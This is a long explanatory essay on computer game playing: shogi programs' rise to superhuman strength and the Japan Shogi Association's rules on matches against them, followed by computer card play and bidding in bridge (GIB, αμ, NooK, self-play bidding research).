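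The professionals won in 2015 partly because they were learning how particular programs behaved, helped by match rules that let them practice beforehand, so their win does not mean that programs had become weaker. Takenobu Takizawa's *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May, 2016)* reports that a year later Yamasaki studied a borrowed copy of Ponanza before their match but still lost both games.

### Had programs caught up by 2015?

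The Information Processing Society of Japan had started its shogi project to mark its 50th anniversary in 2010, with the goal of beating a top professional. Akara's game against Shimizu was the project's first match. The society never got a match against a top professional, but in autumn 2015 it declared the project finished in the announcement that Matsubara wrote.

Matsubara wrote that shogi programs had caught up with top professionals by February 2015, meaning that they would probably win most games in a long series. He defined a top professional as a strong player who had held several titles, such as Meijin or Ryuo, for several years or more. The evidence he cited for the date was a statistical analysis by Yoshiyuki Kotani that appeared in August 2014, so the date must have been a projection from earlier results.

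The match record gave the declaration only moderate support. Over the three team matches, programs won nine games, lost five and drew one. If the two sides had been equal, programs would have won at least nine of the 14 decided games about one time in five. Few of the professionals were title holders, and the professionals had won the most recent match. The declaration was a reasonable judgement of where programs stood, but nobody had tested it directly. That October, in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (2015), Takenobu Takizawa similarly rated the best programs equal to the best people.

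The 2017 match was better evidence, although two games is a small sample. An equal player would win both games a quarter of the time. Ponanza had also won its games against professionals in 2013, 2014 and 2015 and both games against Yamasaki, for seven wins in seven games. An equal player would do that once in 128 tries, ignoring draws. The early opponents were weaker than Sato, but the early versions of Ponanza were also weaker than the 2017 version.

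Sato had held the Meijin title only since 2016, so he did not strictly meet Matsubara's definition of a top professional. Watanabe never played a public match against a program after 2007, and Yoshiharu Habu, whom Igami calls the strongest player of recent times, never played one. Habu had predicted in 1996 that a computer would beat him in 2015.

The highest rating on Floodgate rose from 3626 in May 2015 to 3998 in May 2017. If the scale stayed steady, the later leader would have scored about 90 per cent against the earlier one. Because the ratings come mainly from games between programs, they don't show how the programs compared with people. But if the best programs were level with the best people in 2015, they must have been well ahead two years later.

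Programs drew level with the top players in about 2015. The better date for superhuman play is 2017, because by then a program had beaten the Meijin and newer programs were so much stronger than their predecessors that little doubt remained.

### AlphaZero and NNUE

Seven months after Sato's defeat, Google DeepMind published *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first paper on AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had used self-play to learn the values of shogi pieces, but AlphaZero learned its whole evaluation that way, starting from the rules. A large neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used these estimates to decide which lines to follow.

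DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Elmo, the winner of the May 2017 world computer championship. AlphaZero began to outperform Elmo after two hours of training on a very large number of processors. After 12 hours and 24 million games of training, it won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, lost eight and drew two, which corresponds to a gap of about 400 rating points. But Elmo finished outside the top five in a Japanese tournament that November, so AlphaZero's lead over the strongest program of the day was probably smaller.

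Large networks are slow, and alpha-beta programs depend on scoring millions of positions a second. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu published a solution called NNUE, short for efficiently updatable neural network. Each input pairs a king's square with the place of one non-king piece, on the board or in hand. This extends Bonanza's idea of scoring pieces by their relation to the king. The first layer adds up a list of weights for each of these 38 pieces.

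Most moves change very little of this sum. With 256 units in the layer, adding up all 38 lists takes 9,728 additions. When a piece moves without capturing, the program only subtracts the list for its old square and adds the one for its new square, which takes 512 operations. A capture takes 1,024, because the captured piece also changes place. The program has to recompute the whole sum only when the king moves. The remaining layers are small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

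NNUE soon made the top shogi programs much stronger, and chess programmers adopted it a few years later. Networks closer to AlphaZero's remained competitive. One program of that kind, dlshogi, won the world championship in 2022 and 2023 with the company HEROZ.

The championship of May 2026 drew 55 programs. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second-move shogi players* (2026), Hisui, a new program by the HEROZ engineer Yuhei Omori, tied with Ryfamate on five wins in the final league and won the title on a tiebreak. A beta version of another program, Suisho 11, had a Floodgate rating of 4319 in late June, with 157 wins and 17 losses (*Suisho11beta v922dev pet1204 16T+5a51531*). But it had lost eight of its 14 games against Sora_Ginko, so no program is clearly the best.

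Newer general methods still lose to these specialised programs. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, shogi players that combined search with a trained network scored 0.0 per cent against YaneuraOu, the 2019 champion.

Moving first is now a large advantage among the leading programs. In the 2026 final league, the first player scored 23½ points from 28 games, or 83.9 per cent. People at the tournament worried that a program might eventually find a way for the first player to win every time. The league result cannot show whether such a strategy exists, and shogi, with some 10⁶⁸ positions, is far too large for the methods that solved checkers and Othello.

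## How did the Japan Shogi Association's rules affect matches against computers?

In October 2005 the Japan Shogi Association, which runs the professional game, told its players not to compete against computer programs in public without its permission. At the time, programs were catching up with the best amateurs. For the next 12 years the Association had a large say in which professionals played programs, and when. The record of games between professionals and programs therefore reflects the Association's decisions as well as playing strength.

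### What the Association restricted in 2005

The restriction followed a game in Komatsu on 18 September 2005, when Takanori Hashimoto, a professional 5 dan, played the program Tacos in public without a handicap and narrowly won. JAIST (2005), the research institute whose staff developed Tacos, called the game a first in the history of computer shogi. The professional Kazuki Kimura, in his 2018 lecture *人工知能について思うこと*, says that Tacos was ahead in the opening and the middle game, and that Hashimoto took the lead only in the ending.

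The Association gave two reasons for requiring professionals to get permission before playing computers, according to The Japan Times' *Shogi pros warned not to play computers* (2005). Kazuyoshi Nishimura, a director, said that a single loss could create the impression that professionals were weaker than programs. Kunio Yonenaga, the president, said that a match with a computer had "a market value of its own" and that he wanted to be cautious about easy offers. The article mentioned no fee.

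Kimura remembers the same two motives. If professionals kept accepting casual invitations, one of them would eventually lose, and press coverage of the loss could damage trust in all of them. Yonenaga also wanted any match between a person and a program to be a major event with a sponsor.

The Association was not hostile to programs. In July 2005 it arranged for the program Gekisashi to play Kimura and Akira Watanabe, who each started without a bishop. Watanabe won and Kimura lost. A week after news of the restriction, it hosted a tournament for eight leading programs. Yonenaga had supervised the production of a shogi program for beginners.

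The association's concern about a single loss was reasonable. Programs still made very poor opening moves in 2005, so a win for Tacos that year could have misled people, as the single win by Samuel's checkers program had. When Akara beat the women's title holder Ichiyo Shimizu in 2010, Improbable Research's *Computer beats a top human in Japanese chess* (2010) repeated reports that a computer had beaten "a top-rank shogi player" for the first time, although Akara had not yet played any of the leading players in the main professional system.

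Professionals also had reason to worry about money, because they earn their living from sponsored tournaments. In 2018 Kimura was still uneasy that sponsors might stop paying for human championships once everyone knew a program was stronger.

### Who arranged the matches and who paid

The restriction nearly ended public games between professionals and programs for several years. Takenobu Takizawa's *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)* (2019) lists only two from 2006 to 2010, compared with 35 between programs and strong amateurs. The programs won 21 of the 35, including ten of 11 in 2010. After two amateur champions lost to programs at the 2008 computer championship, the professional Yasuaki Murayama, a commentator there, said it was the professionals' turn to play.

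The first of the two exceptions was Watanabe's game against Bonanza in March 2007. The brokerage Daiwa Securities sponsored the game to launch a new tournament, the Daiwa Securities Cup. Kimura thought Watanabe looked extremely tense. Watanabe had to build a lead before the ending, where programs were strongest, and he knew how much publicity a loss would bring.

The second, Akara's game against Shimizu, took nearly three years to arrange. Officials of the Information Processing Society of Japan came up with the idea over drinks late in 2007. Hideyuki Nakashima, who chaired the society's shogi project, recalls that they wanted a program to play Yoshiharu Habu, the leading player of his generation. The Association's first response was encouraging, according to Matsubara, but professionals expect payment for a prominent match, and the society had to find the money. The 2008 financial crisis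 began soon after the project did. The sponsor the society had counted on declined, and Nakashima found no other.

The society had hoped to begin the matches by March 2010. Instead, it delivered a formal challenge on 2 April 2010, partly to attract sponsors. In the text, which TechWave (2010) printed, the society claimed that after 35 years of work it had a program fit to rank with the Meijin. The Association wrote back that it admired the challengers' nerve and had chosen Shimizu as their first opponent.

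If the program won, it would play a male professional next, and if it lost, it would play an amateur. The Association thought it could wait about five years before having the Meijin play. Nakashima hoped to win so convincingly that the Meijin would have to play sooner.

The Denou-sen matches, which began with Yonenaga's own loss in 2012, became the large sponsored event he had wanted. Dwango, the company behind the video site Niconico, organised and broadcast them. In 2013 five professionals took part, some volunteers and others nominated by colleagues. From 2016 the professionals held a tournament to choose one player for a two-game match, so a title holder faced a program only if he entered the tournament and won it, as the Meijin, Amahiko Sato, did before the 2017 match.

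### Time limits, hardware and practice

The organisers of the 2017 match gave each side five hours because they thought three was too short and six would tire the human player. After that, each player had a minute a move. Kimura considers this enough for a professional to play at full strength.

Hardware was unrestricted at first. According to a 2013 article in the society's magazine, the GPS Shogi team assembled about 700 computers that year, mostly iMacs, to build the strongest player it could. The single-processor limit of 2014 made the games a better test of the programs themselves but probably weakened some of them.

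Practice mattered more. *清水女流王将 vs あから2010* (2011) explains that Akara's team prepared a small opening book especially for the 2010 game against Shimizu, and that Akara's second move came from it. Takenobu Takizawa had wanted Shimizu to practise against programs and hear an explanation of how they played. He thought a professional without this experience would be at a considerable disadvantage.

From 2014, professionals had the advantage in preparation. The organisers lent them a copy of the program they would face, and its author could not improve it before the match. A player could try the same opening many times and look for a mistake that the program would repeat.

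This took a great deal of work. Yonenaga had spent as much time on his 2012 game as an active professional would, looking for the program's habits and weaknesses, and still lost. Most professionals also had tournaments to prepare for, and Kimura admits he did not want to play in the series because of the extra burden.

### How professionals used the programs' weaknesses in 2015

The professionals won the 2015 team match 3–2, and two of their wins involved faults in the programs.

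The first was a gap in the code of the program Selene. A bishop that promotes keeps its old moves and gains new ones, so a player almost never has a reason to decline. Programmers could save time by leaving out moves in which a bishop reaches the promotion zone without promoting, a shortcut Takizawa describes in the program Bonanza. Takuya Nagase knew from practice that Selene could not handle such moves. He gave check with a bishop he had deliberately not promoted, and Selene lost the game because it made an illegal move that ignored the check. Nagase appears to have been winning already, so the fault probably didn't change who won.

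In the last game, Chikara Akutsu exploited a flaw in a program called AWAKE. He left a gap in his position that led AWAKE to drop a bishop deep in his territory, where he could trap it. An amateur had already beaten AWAKE this way at a promotional event. The rules did not allow AWAKE's author, Ryoichi Kose, to correct the flaw, and he resigned after only 21 moves.

Without the AWAKE game, the match would have been level at 2–2, and if AWAKE had won it, the programs would have won 3–2. The result is therefore weak evidence of who would have won if the programmers had been free to fix faults between games. It does show that a program could beat most professionals and still lose to one who had time to study it. This affects when shogi programs can be called superhuman, because a program that loses whenever an opponent repeats a known trick is not reliably stronger than human players. By 2016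 Ponanza could beat a professional who had studied a copy of it.

### The accusation against Hiroyuki Miura

Once a program on a phone could advise a professional, the Association had to prevent cheating as well as regulate matches. In October 2016 it announced that players could no longer have electronic devices during official games. A few days later, on 12 October, it announced that Hiroyuki Miura, the challenger for the Ryuo title, had withdrawn from the match three days before it was due to start. Officials had questioned Miura, who had lost to GPS Shogi in 2013, because other players suspected that he was consulting a program when he left the board.

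In an Asahi Shimbun report reposted as *Top shogi player cheating*, Miura called the accusation false and said he could not play while people doubted him. The Association suspended him for the rest of the year, and another player took his place in the title match.

An outside committee of lawyers examined Miura's phone and computers and reported in December that it had found no evidence of cheating. Some players had suspected him because many of his moves matched a program's choices. The committee rejected this as proof, since the rate of agreement varied between analyses and other professionals had similar rates. It still concluded that the Association had had little choice but to suspend him, given the suspicions at the time. The Association apologised to Miura, its president resigned in January 2017, and the two sides reached a settlement that May.

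Good professionals often choose the same moves as a program, even more so after studying with one, so counting matching moves can easily make an honest player look guilty of cheating. Keeping devices away from players is more reliable.

The new rules took effect on 14 December 2016. BBC Monitoring's *Japan shogi players face smartphone ban* reported that players would have to leave their phones in lockers and stay in the venue until the game ended. The Washington Times (2016) added that players would pass through metal detectors and that the Association would permanently expel anyone caught cheating.

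### Programs in professional shogi since 2017

The 2017 match was the last of the Denou-sen series, and the Association does not appear to have held another official match against a program. Kimura said in 2018 that he did not expect anyone to want to challenge a program again.

Programs are now used to provide commentary on professional games. Dwango began showing a program's evaluation during the early team matches so that beginners could see who was ahead. A pawn was worth about 150 points, and 9,999 meant a forced checkmate. Kimura found it very unpleasant to give his expert opinion and then hear that the program's evaluation was different, though this became easier once the Meijin had lost and viewers no longer expected commentators to be right every time. Some viewers complained that the numbers spoiled the suspense of a close game.

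The practice has nevertheless spread. Shiba and Noda, two program developers, say in their mid-2020s slides *将棋AIの進化と最前線* that professional organisations use Shiba's program in their broadcasts, and that the Asahi and Mainichi newspapers use it on YouTube.

Professionals also study with programs. Matsubara noted in 2015 that they were adopting new moves first played by programs. By 2018, Kimura says, many would set up an opening on the computer and ask for the next few moves, which often decided the game. Some had given up practising with other people. He thought studying with programs could help players far from Tokyo and Osaka, who had few strong partners nearby, but some who copied the program's moves without understanding them had not improved at all.

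Kimura's generation had learned to build a strong defence around the king before attacking. Professionals who studied with programs found that an early attack often worked better, and they began to advance their knights much sooner, even though a knight in shogi can't move backward.

Kosaku's *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* examines official games from April 2011 to March 2022. It discusses openings that professionals copied from programs, as well as ranging rook, in which a player moves the rook across the board at the start. Some professionals still choose ranging rook even though programs rate it poorly.

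### Did the rules delay the date of superhuman play?

The restriction can't have hidden superhuman play in its first five years. Takizawa judges that programs had reached the level of an average professional by 2010, but not that of the top players. In 2012 Watanabe told the Asahi Shimbun that he rated them at professional 4 dan, the lowest professional grade. If the Meijin had agreed to a series of games in those years, he would probably have won it. Takizawa regrets that programs didn't play more games against top professionals, because those games would have shown how quickly the gap was closing.

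Programs' strength relative to professionals is harder to judge from 2013 to 2017. Ponanza won all its games against professionals in those years. Looking back, Kimura thinks it may have passed them early on, though he did not want to admit it then. Programmers were more confident. Kimura heard Hiroyuki Iida, a professional player turned computer scientist whose group wrote Tacos, say in a 2014 talk that a program could beat professionals even after giving up its rook. Kimura did not believe him, and no match tested the claim.

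If programs drew level with the top players in about 2015, a long series against the Meijin might have been even that year and clearly in the computer's favor in 2016. The Association's control over which players could face computers therefore probably delayed the recorded date by about one year, and by no more than two or three. A delay of two or three years would mean that Ponanza, or a program running on hundreds of machines, was reliably better than the Meijin by 2014, and there is no good evidence for that.

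Some of that delay would have happened without any restriction, because the society spent more than two years looking for money and many professionals did not want to spend months preparing for an opponent that could harm their reputation. The Association's approach also improved the evidence of the programs' strength in one respect. Without it, the first professional loss might have been a casual game on a stage in Komatsu, and people might have dated the programs' success from there. The matches that Yonenaga wanted gave the players long time limits and serious preparation, so the Meijin's loss in 2017 was hard to blame on a lack of either.

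## How well do computers play the cards in bridge?

Tom Throop wrote a bridge program in 1958, but 40 years later most programs were still slightly weaker than an average club player. Ginsberg (2011; first published 2001) quotes Bob Hamman, a seven-time world team champion, as saying in 1994 that bridge programs "would have to improve to be hopeless." In 1990 Zia Mahmood, another leading player, had offered £1 million to anyone whose program could beat him. He withdrew the offer after Matthew Ginsberg of the University of Oregon produced GIB, which lost to him only narrowly in 1998.

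GIB's strength lay in playing the cards. Its bidding in the auction was weaker, as it was for every program.

### The first championships

Early programs imitated people by trying to recognise which technique a deal called for. One such technique is the finesse, in which a player leads toward a king and jack and plays the jack, hoping that the opponent who has just played holds the queen. Throop's later program, Bridge Baron, planned the play as a series of techniques instead of single cards. Ginsberg reports that this planning improved the program by about a third of an IMP a deal. He puts the gap between an average club player and an expert at about 1.5 IMPs, and says the best players in the world are another half an IMP ahead.

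Contests between programs were small and informal at first. Some programmers held one at Throop's home in 1994, which Bridge Baron won, according to Jack Bridge's *World Computer Bridge Championship Contestants*. Alvin Levy, who later organised the official contest, recalls in *1997 Baron Barclay World Computer Bridge Championship* (1997) that one planned for 1996 did not take place because no one took it seriously. The American Contract Bridge League held the first World Computer-Bridge Championship in Albuquerque in 1997, and Bridge Baron won that too.

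GIB won the World Computer Bridge Championship in 1998 and 1999. In the 1998 knockout rounds it beat Bridge Baron by 84 IMPs over 48 deals and Q-Plus Bridge by 63 IMPs over 64 deals. Its rivals soon replaced their card-play rules with GIB's method.

### How GIB chose a card

David Levy, whose company had written the Othello program The Moor, proposed the basic method in 1989. GIB was the first strong program to use it.

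1. GIB dealt the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, keeping only deals that fitted the bidding and the cards played so far.
2. For each card it could play, it solved every deal double-dummy, which means working out the best play for both sides with all four hands visible.
3. It averaged the results for each card and played the one with the best average.

This needs a very fast solver. Ginsberg's solver saved time by storing one result for many similar positions. If a search showed that only the ace, king and queen of spades ever won a trick by rank, the program treated all the lower spades as the same card. It could then solve a full deal in about a second, examining 18,000 positions on average. The conventional search he compared it with generally could not solve full deals.

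GIB also took account of the cards its opponents did not play. Suppose GIB leads a low spade and West does not play the king, and that withholding it would be a mistake in 80 per cent of the deals where he has it. If West had an even chance of holding the king beforehand, and he avoids such mistakes, the chance is now one in six. GIB therefore gave less weight in the average to deals where West had the king.

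### GIB against people

Ginsberg first tested GIB on Bridge Master, a set of 180 problems in which the solver plays as declarer and the software rearranges the defenders' cards to punish any mistake. GIB solved 100 of the problems, while Bridge Baron solved fewer than a fifth.

In 1998 the organisers of the world championships in France invited GIB to the Par Contest, where it faced 34 of the best card players in the world. Each contestant played 12 very hard deals over two days. GIB led at the halfway mark and finished twelfth, with 11,210 points out of 24,000. Michael Rosenberg won with 16,850. GIB lost about 6,000 points because it failed to interpret the bidding it was given, and about another 6,000 on deals where the right play combined several chances.

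That year GIB also played 14 deals against Mahmood and Rosenberg and lost by about 6 IMPs. The result of a single deal has a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs, so luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 IMPs over 14 deals. Ginsberg thought GIB had been luckier than its opponents.

The Par Contest is the better evidence, and it supports his claim that GIB played the cards at about expert level. The evidence on its overall play is less favourable. Early versions of GIB ranked close to the club average over thousands of deals on OKbridge, an internet club with some 15,000 members. Chip Martel, a world champion and computer scientist, predicted in 1997 that GIB would be the best player in the world by about 2003, but it stopped competing in the championships after 2000.

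### Two faults in the method

The first fault is strategy fusion. In the following position, there are no trumps and the declarer needs all six remaining tricks. Dummy is the declarer's partner's hand, which is face up.

| Hand | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | K J 2 | A K 2 | none |
| Declarer | A 10 3 | 4 3 | A |

The opponents hold the other seven spades (including the queen), three hearts and two other cards. West leads a diamond, which the declarer will win with the ace. Dummy has no diamonds and must throw a card away.

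- If dummy throws the 2 of hearts, the declarer needs three spade tricks and has to work out who has the queen. If West has it, he leads the 3 and plays dummy's jack. If East has it, he plays dummy's king instead and then leads the jack.
- If dummy throws the 2 of spades, he needs only the ace and king of spades, but dummy's last heart must also win a trick. It will if the three missing hearts split 2–1 between the opponents.

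The chance of a 2–1 split is 82 per cent. The declarer will guess the spades correctly about half the time, or about 60 per cent of the time at best if he can work out how many spades each opponent holds. He should therefore throw the spade.

A program using GIB's original method throws the heart. It solves each random deal with all the cards visible, so it plays the jack whenever West has the queen and the king whenever East has it, and it makes all six tricks in all 50 deals. Throwing the spade gets a lower average because it fails in some of the deals where one opponent has all three hearts. No real declarer could switch between the jack and the king in this way, because he must choose the same card in every deal that looks the same to him.

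*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives a related example, a spade suit of K J 10 7 opposite A 9 8 6. The solver always finds four tricks, although the declarer has only about an even chance of making them. The method also never plays a card just to gain information, because the solver already knows where every card is.

The second fault, non-locality, remains even if the program has to play the same card in every possible layout of the hidden cards. Suppose there are three layouts, and an opponent can reply to the declarer's card with X or Y. After X, the declarer can win only in layout 1. After Y, he can choose a play that wins in layout 1 or one that wins in layouts 2 and 3.

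The second play is better if the declarer considers only the position after Y. But if the opponent can tell where the cards are, he will reply X in layouts 2 and 3 and Y in layout 1, and a declarer who makes that play will never win. If the declarer instead plays for layout 1 after either reply, he wins one time in three. A program that picks the best play in each position separately cannot find this plan.

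### Attempts to repair it

To address this, Ginsberg had GIB look for a single plan that won as many of the random deals as possible. GIB went through the deals in order and added each one to a list if some plan could still win every deal on the list. It then moved the deals it had left out nearer the front and tried again. In the six-trick position, one plan wins every deal in which the hearts split 2–1, while a plan that depends on guessing who holds the queen wins only about half the deals, so this method throws the spade.

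| Problems | Number | Original GIB | Revised GIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Master | 180 | 100 | 163 |
| 1998 Par Contest | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| 1990 Par Contest | 18 | 8 | 14 |

The improvement in ordinary play was much smaller, about 0.1 IMPs a deal in matches between the two versions. Composers design problem deals to have one difficult solution, and most ordinary deals do not test a declarer in this way.

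Cazenave and Ventos's program, αμ (AlphaMu), deals with both faults. It records each plan as a row with one number per layout, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the three-layout example, it stores both [1 0 0] and [0 1 1] for the position after Y, since each wins in a layout where the other loses. The position after X has only [1 0 0]. The opponent picks the worse reply for the declarer in each layout, so αμ combines a row from X with a row from Y by taking the lower number in each place. Combining X's [1 0 0] with Y's [1 0 0] gives [1 0 0], and combining it with Y's [0 1 1] gives [0 0 0], so αμ finds the plan that wins in layout 1.

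The program looks ahead a chosen number of declarer's cards, playing the same card in every layout, and then solves the rest double-dummy. Looking one card ahead is the same as GIB's original method.

αμ improved only modestly on the older method. Cazenave and Ventos tested both on 500 deals at three no-trumps, a contract to win nine tricks, choosing deals that the older method won between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. With 20 random layouts per decision, the older method made the contract on 60.2 per cent of the deals, compared with 63.0 per cent for αμ looking two cards ahead and 62.0 per cent looking three ahead. The best gain was therefore 14 deals out of 500, and some of that could be luck. With 40 layouts, the best gain was less than one percentage point. αμ was also slower, taking about 1.2 seconds a card when looking three ahead, compared with 0.1 for the older method.

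In *Optimizing αμ*, Cazenave, Legras and Ventos (2021) made the αμ search about three times as fast. They also wrote that the best bridge programs were still far from professional level and closer to good amateurs. Ginsberg's estimate 20 years earlier was higher. He believed that GIB was at about expert level overall, although its bidding was not.

The computer championships cannot show which estimate is right, because the programs play only each other. The Dutch program Jack won several titles from 2001 onward, and the French program Wbridge5 won from 2016 to 2018. A single title is also weak evidence of which program is best. In 2015, according to *19th World Computer-Bridge Championship*, the knockout matches lasted 64 deals. In a match of that length, a program that was better by half an IMP a deal, the gap between an expert and the best players in the world, would still lose about one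 time in four.

### NooK and the 2022 challenge

Ventos co-founded the French company NukkAI, which invited eight world champions to Paris in March 2022 to compete with its program NooK. Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge*, quoting the Guardian, reports that there were 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, with no auction. Each champion played the declarer's and dummy's cards against two robots that were among the best bridge programs of the time. NooK's results on the same deals were compared with the champions'.

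NooK won 67 of the 80 sets, or about 84 per cent, according to Analytics India Magazine. The Telegraph's *How AI Learned to Win at Bridge* gives the final totals as 6,147 for NooK and 5,238 for the champions. If the two sides had been equally good, NooK would have had less than a one in a billion chance of winning that many sets.

NooK worked differently from the large neural networks that had mastered Go and shogi. Its approach came from probabilistic inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton's group at Imperial College London had developed over 20 years, according to the college's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*. A program of this kind learns rules from examples and attaches a probability to each. A hypothetical rule for bridge is "if West leads a low heart against no-trumps, he has at least four hearts, with probability 0.8." People can read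 and check such rules, which is why Muggleton calls the approach "white box" AI.

Fortune (2022) describes NooK as neurosymbolic, a term for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Rules and search work well together in bridge, because a program can use rules to infer which hidden hands are likely and then search for the card that does best against them. GIB already worked this way, but its programmers wrote its bidding rules by hand.

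### What the challenge left out

The challenge tested only the declarer's play, not bidding, defense or cooperation with a partner. Declarer's play was already the strongest part of GIB's game in 2001, partly because the declarer sees both of his side's hands and has no partner to consult.

The robot opponents also matter. Ginsberg notes that good declarers often set problems for defenders who cannot see all the cards. A champion who has spent years learning what misleads people may benefit less from that skill against robots. Robots also tend to repeat their habits, and a program that practises against similar robots can learn to exploit them. The scores don't show how much either of these affected the result.

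Noam Brown, who had helped write a program that beat professionals at multiplayer poker, argued that NooK had not beaten human champions at bridge. It had skipped the bidding, which he called the hardest part, and had not played with people, who adapt in ways that a fixed program does not. He considered bridge still unsolved and thought credit for beating the world champions should go to the team that actually did so. *Bridge to Explainable AI* likewise credits NooK with winning at "a core aspect of the game".

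Brown's objection is right about bridge as a whole, but the challenge is good evidence that by 2022 a program could play the declarer's cards against robots better than leading champions could. Showing that a program could also do this against human defenders would take another match, in which the champions defend as well as declare.

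## Why is bidding with a partner harder for bridge programs?

GIB played its cards at about expert level in 1998, but neither it nor any later program has been shown to bid as well as experts. Yeh, Hsieh and Lin, in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name bidding as the main reason computers do not outperform expert players. Rong, Qin and An write in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that players at world championships differ so little in card play that the bidding decides who wins.

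### A code of 38 calls

The number in a bid is how many tricks beyond six the bidder's side must win, so a side that bids four hearts must win ten tricks with hearts as trumps. A bid combines a number from one to seven with clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades or no-trumps, in rising order, which makes 35 possible bids. A player can also pass, double the opponents' bid to raise the stakes, or redouble, for a total of 38 calls. Each bid must rank above the one before, and the auction ends when three players in a row pass after a bid.

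Partners may not talk about their cards, so they describe them through their calls. A player can hold any of 635 billion hands, but the dealer has only 36 choices for the first call. Each bid must also be higher than the last, so fewer remain as the auction goes on. After a bid of four hearts, only 17 are left.

In this example, North deals and the opponents always pass. Players value a hand by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack.

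| Hand | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, 16 points | A 7 2 | K Q 8 3 | A K 4 | 9 5 2 |
| South, 10 points | K 9 5 | A J 7 4 | Q 8 5 3 | 8 4 |

1. North bids one no-trump. In Standard American, a common bidding system, this shows 15 to 17 points and an even spread of suits.
2. South bids two clubs, although he has only two of them. By agreement, this asks whether North has four hearts or four spades.
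3. North bids two hearts to show four hearts.
4. South now knows that the pair has eight hearts and at least 25 points, which is usually enough for ten tricks. He bids four hearts and everyone passes.

Four hearts makes if the five missing hearts split 3–2, and it scores 420 points. Stopping in two hearts would have scored 170 for the same ten tricks. Without the two-club question, South might have bid three no-trumps, which needs nine tricks. The opponents have eight clubs, and about two times in three one of them has at least five. That opponent can usually win enough club tricks to defeat three no-trumps.

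Any of these bids could also have become the contract. If North had forgotten the agreement and passed two clubs, the pair would have needed eight tricks with five trumps against the opponents' eight.

The opponents hear every call too. West, with strong clubs, could have doubled two clubs to suggest that East lead them. A call can also help the opponents by accident. The Bridge Bot Championship site describes a 2018 semifinal in which WBridge5 held two certain trump tricks against six hearts, a contract that needs 12 of the 13 tricks. It doubled, which warned Q-Plus Bridge that the trumps split badly. Q-Plus Bridge moved to six no-trumps, which nobody could defeat, and WBridge5 lost 14 IMPs. It would probably have lost almost none by passing.

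### Why pairs must explain their bids

The rules of bridge entitle players to know what their opponents' bids mean. According to *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020), tournaments ensure this by having pairs disclose their agreements in advance or during the deal, and by limiting which agreements they may use. Some expert pairs have hundreds of pages of notes, so without these rules a pair could win by using a code that its opponents had no time to work out.

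A program that invents its own bidding code by self-play has trouble with human partners and with the rules. Suppose it has learned to ask about hearts and spades with two diamonds instead of two clubs. This works just as well when both partners are copies of the program, but a human partner may think the bid shows diamonds, pass, and leave the pair in a hopeless contract. The rules also let the opponents ask what the bid means, but the code exists only as millions of numbers in a network. The program could answer by dealing random hands, keeping those on which it would make the bid, and reporting what they have in common. Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by ignoring the disclosure rules in their tests.

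### The limits of hand-written systems

Most bridge programs have used bidding rules that programmers wrote from human systems. Rong and colleagues note that these rules are often vague, such as doubling only if "strong enough", and that they sometimes conflict. Under one rule, a player with at least four cards in both clubs and diamonds opens the bidding with one diamond. Under another, the player opens with the longer of the two suits. A player with five clubs and four diamonds cannot follow both.

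Ginsberg tried to improve on GIB's bidding rules by adding search. As in its card play, GIB dealt random hands that fitted the auction so far. It then used the rules to finish the auction after each possible bid and chose the bid with the best double-dummy result. Ginsberg found that this could make the bidding worse. If the rules were too cautious, GIB bid aggressively to make up for the caution it expected from its partner. The partner did the same, and together they bid too high.

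Errors in the rules also caused trouble. If the rules gave a foolish response to a rare bid such as seven diamonds, GIB would make that bid often, because it predicted a response that real opponents would not give.

### Programs that learned to bid

Yeh and Lin (2016) trained a network to bid from the raw cards, without any human bidding system, by learning to predict how well each bid would turn out. Their program assumed that the opponents always passed, and its auctions had at most five bids, whereas more than 83 per cent of auctions in expert play are longer. Lockhart and colleagues list its margin over WBridge5 as 0.20 IMPs a deal.

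Rong and colleagues built a program that could bid against opponents who also bid. They trained one network to estimate the partner's cards and another to choose a call, using about a million deals from expert tournaments. The program then practised on two million random deals against earlier versions of itself. It did not estimate the opponents' cards, because moving cards between the two opponents usually changed the number of tricks much less than changing the partner's hand did. After self-play, the program beat the version that had only copied experts by about 2.3 IMPs a deal.

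Qucheng Gong, Yu Jiang and Yuandong Tian at Facebook left out the expert records and trained a program by self-play alone. It beat WBridge5 too, but Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, explain why ordinary self-play can get stuck. An opening bid of two hearts used to show a very strong hand, and most players now use it for a weak hand with many hearts, mainly to take bidding room from the opponents. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

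| | Partner takes it as strong | Partner takes it as weak |
|---|---|---|
| Opener uses it for strong hands | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Opener uses it for weak hands | −3.0 | +1.2 |

The modern meaning of the bid is better, but a pair using the old one loses four points if only one partner switches. A method that improves one player at a time will therefore never adopt the modern meaning.

Two opponents without partners do not face this difficulty in the same way. Lockhart and colleagues note that in a strictly competitive two-player game, if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both are already playing as well as possible. Self-play has done very well in such games, even those with hidden information. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (October 2026) reported that Ataraxos, a program trained largely by self-play, had beaten Pim Niemeijer, the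 most successful player in the history of the board game Stratego, by 15 wins to one with four draws.

Tian and colleagues first tried their remedy, joint policy search, on small games. In one, a player sees a number from 0 to 127 and sends seven yes-or-no signals, and the partner guesses the number. A perfect code is easy to write down, but pairs trained with a standard self-play method got the number right only about 2 per cent of the time. Another method reached 85 per cent, and joint policy search improved its solutions until the pair was always right.

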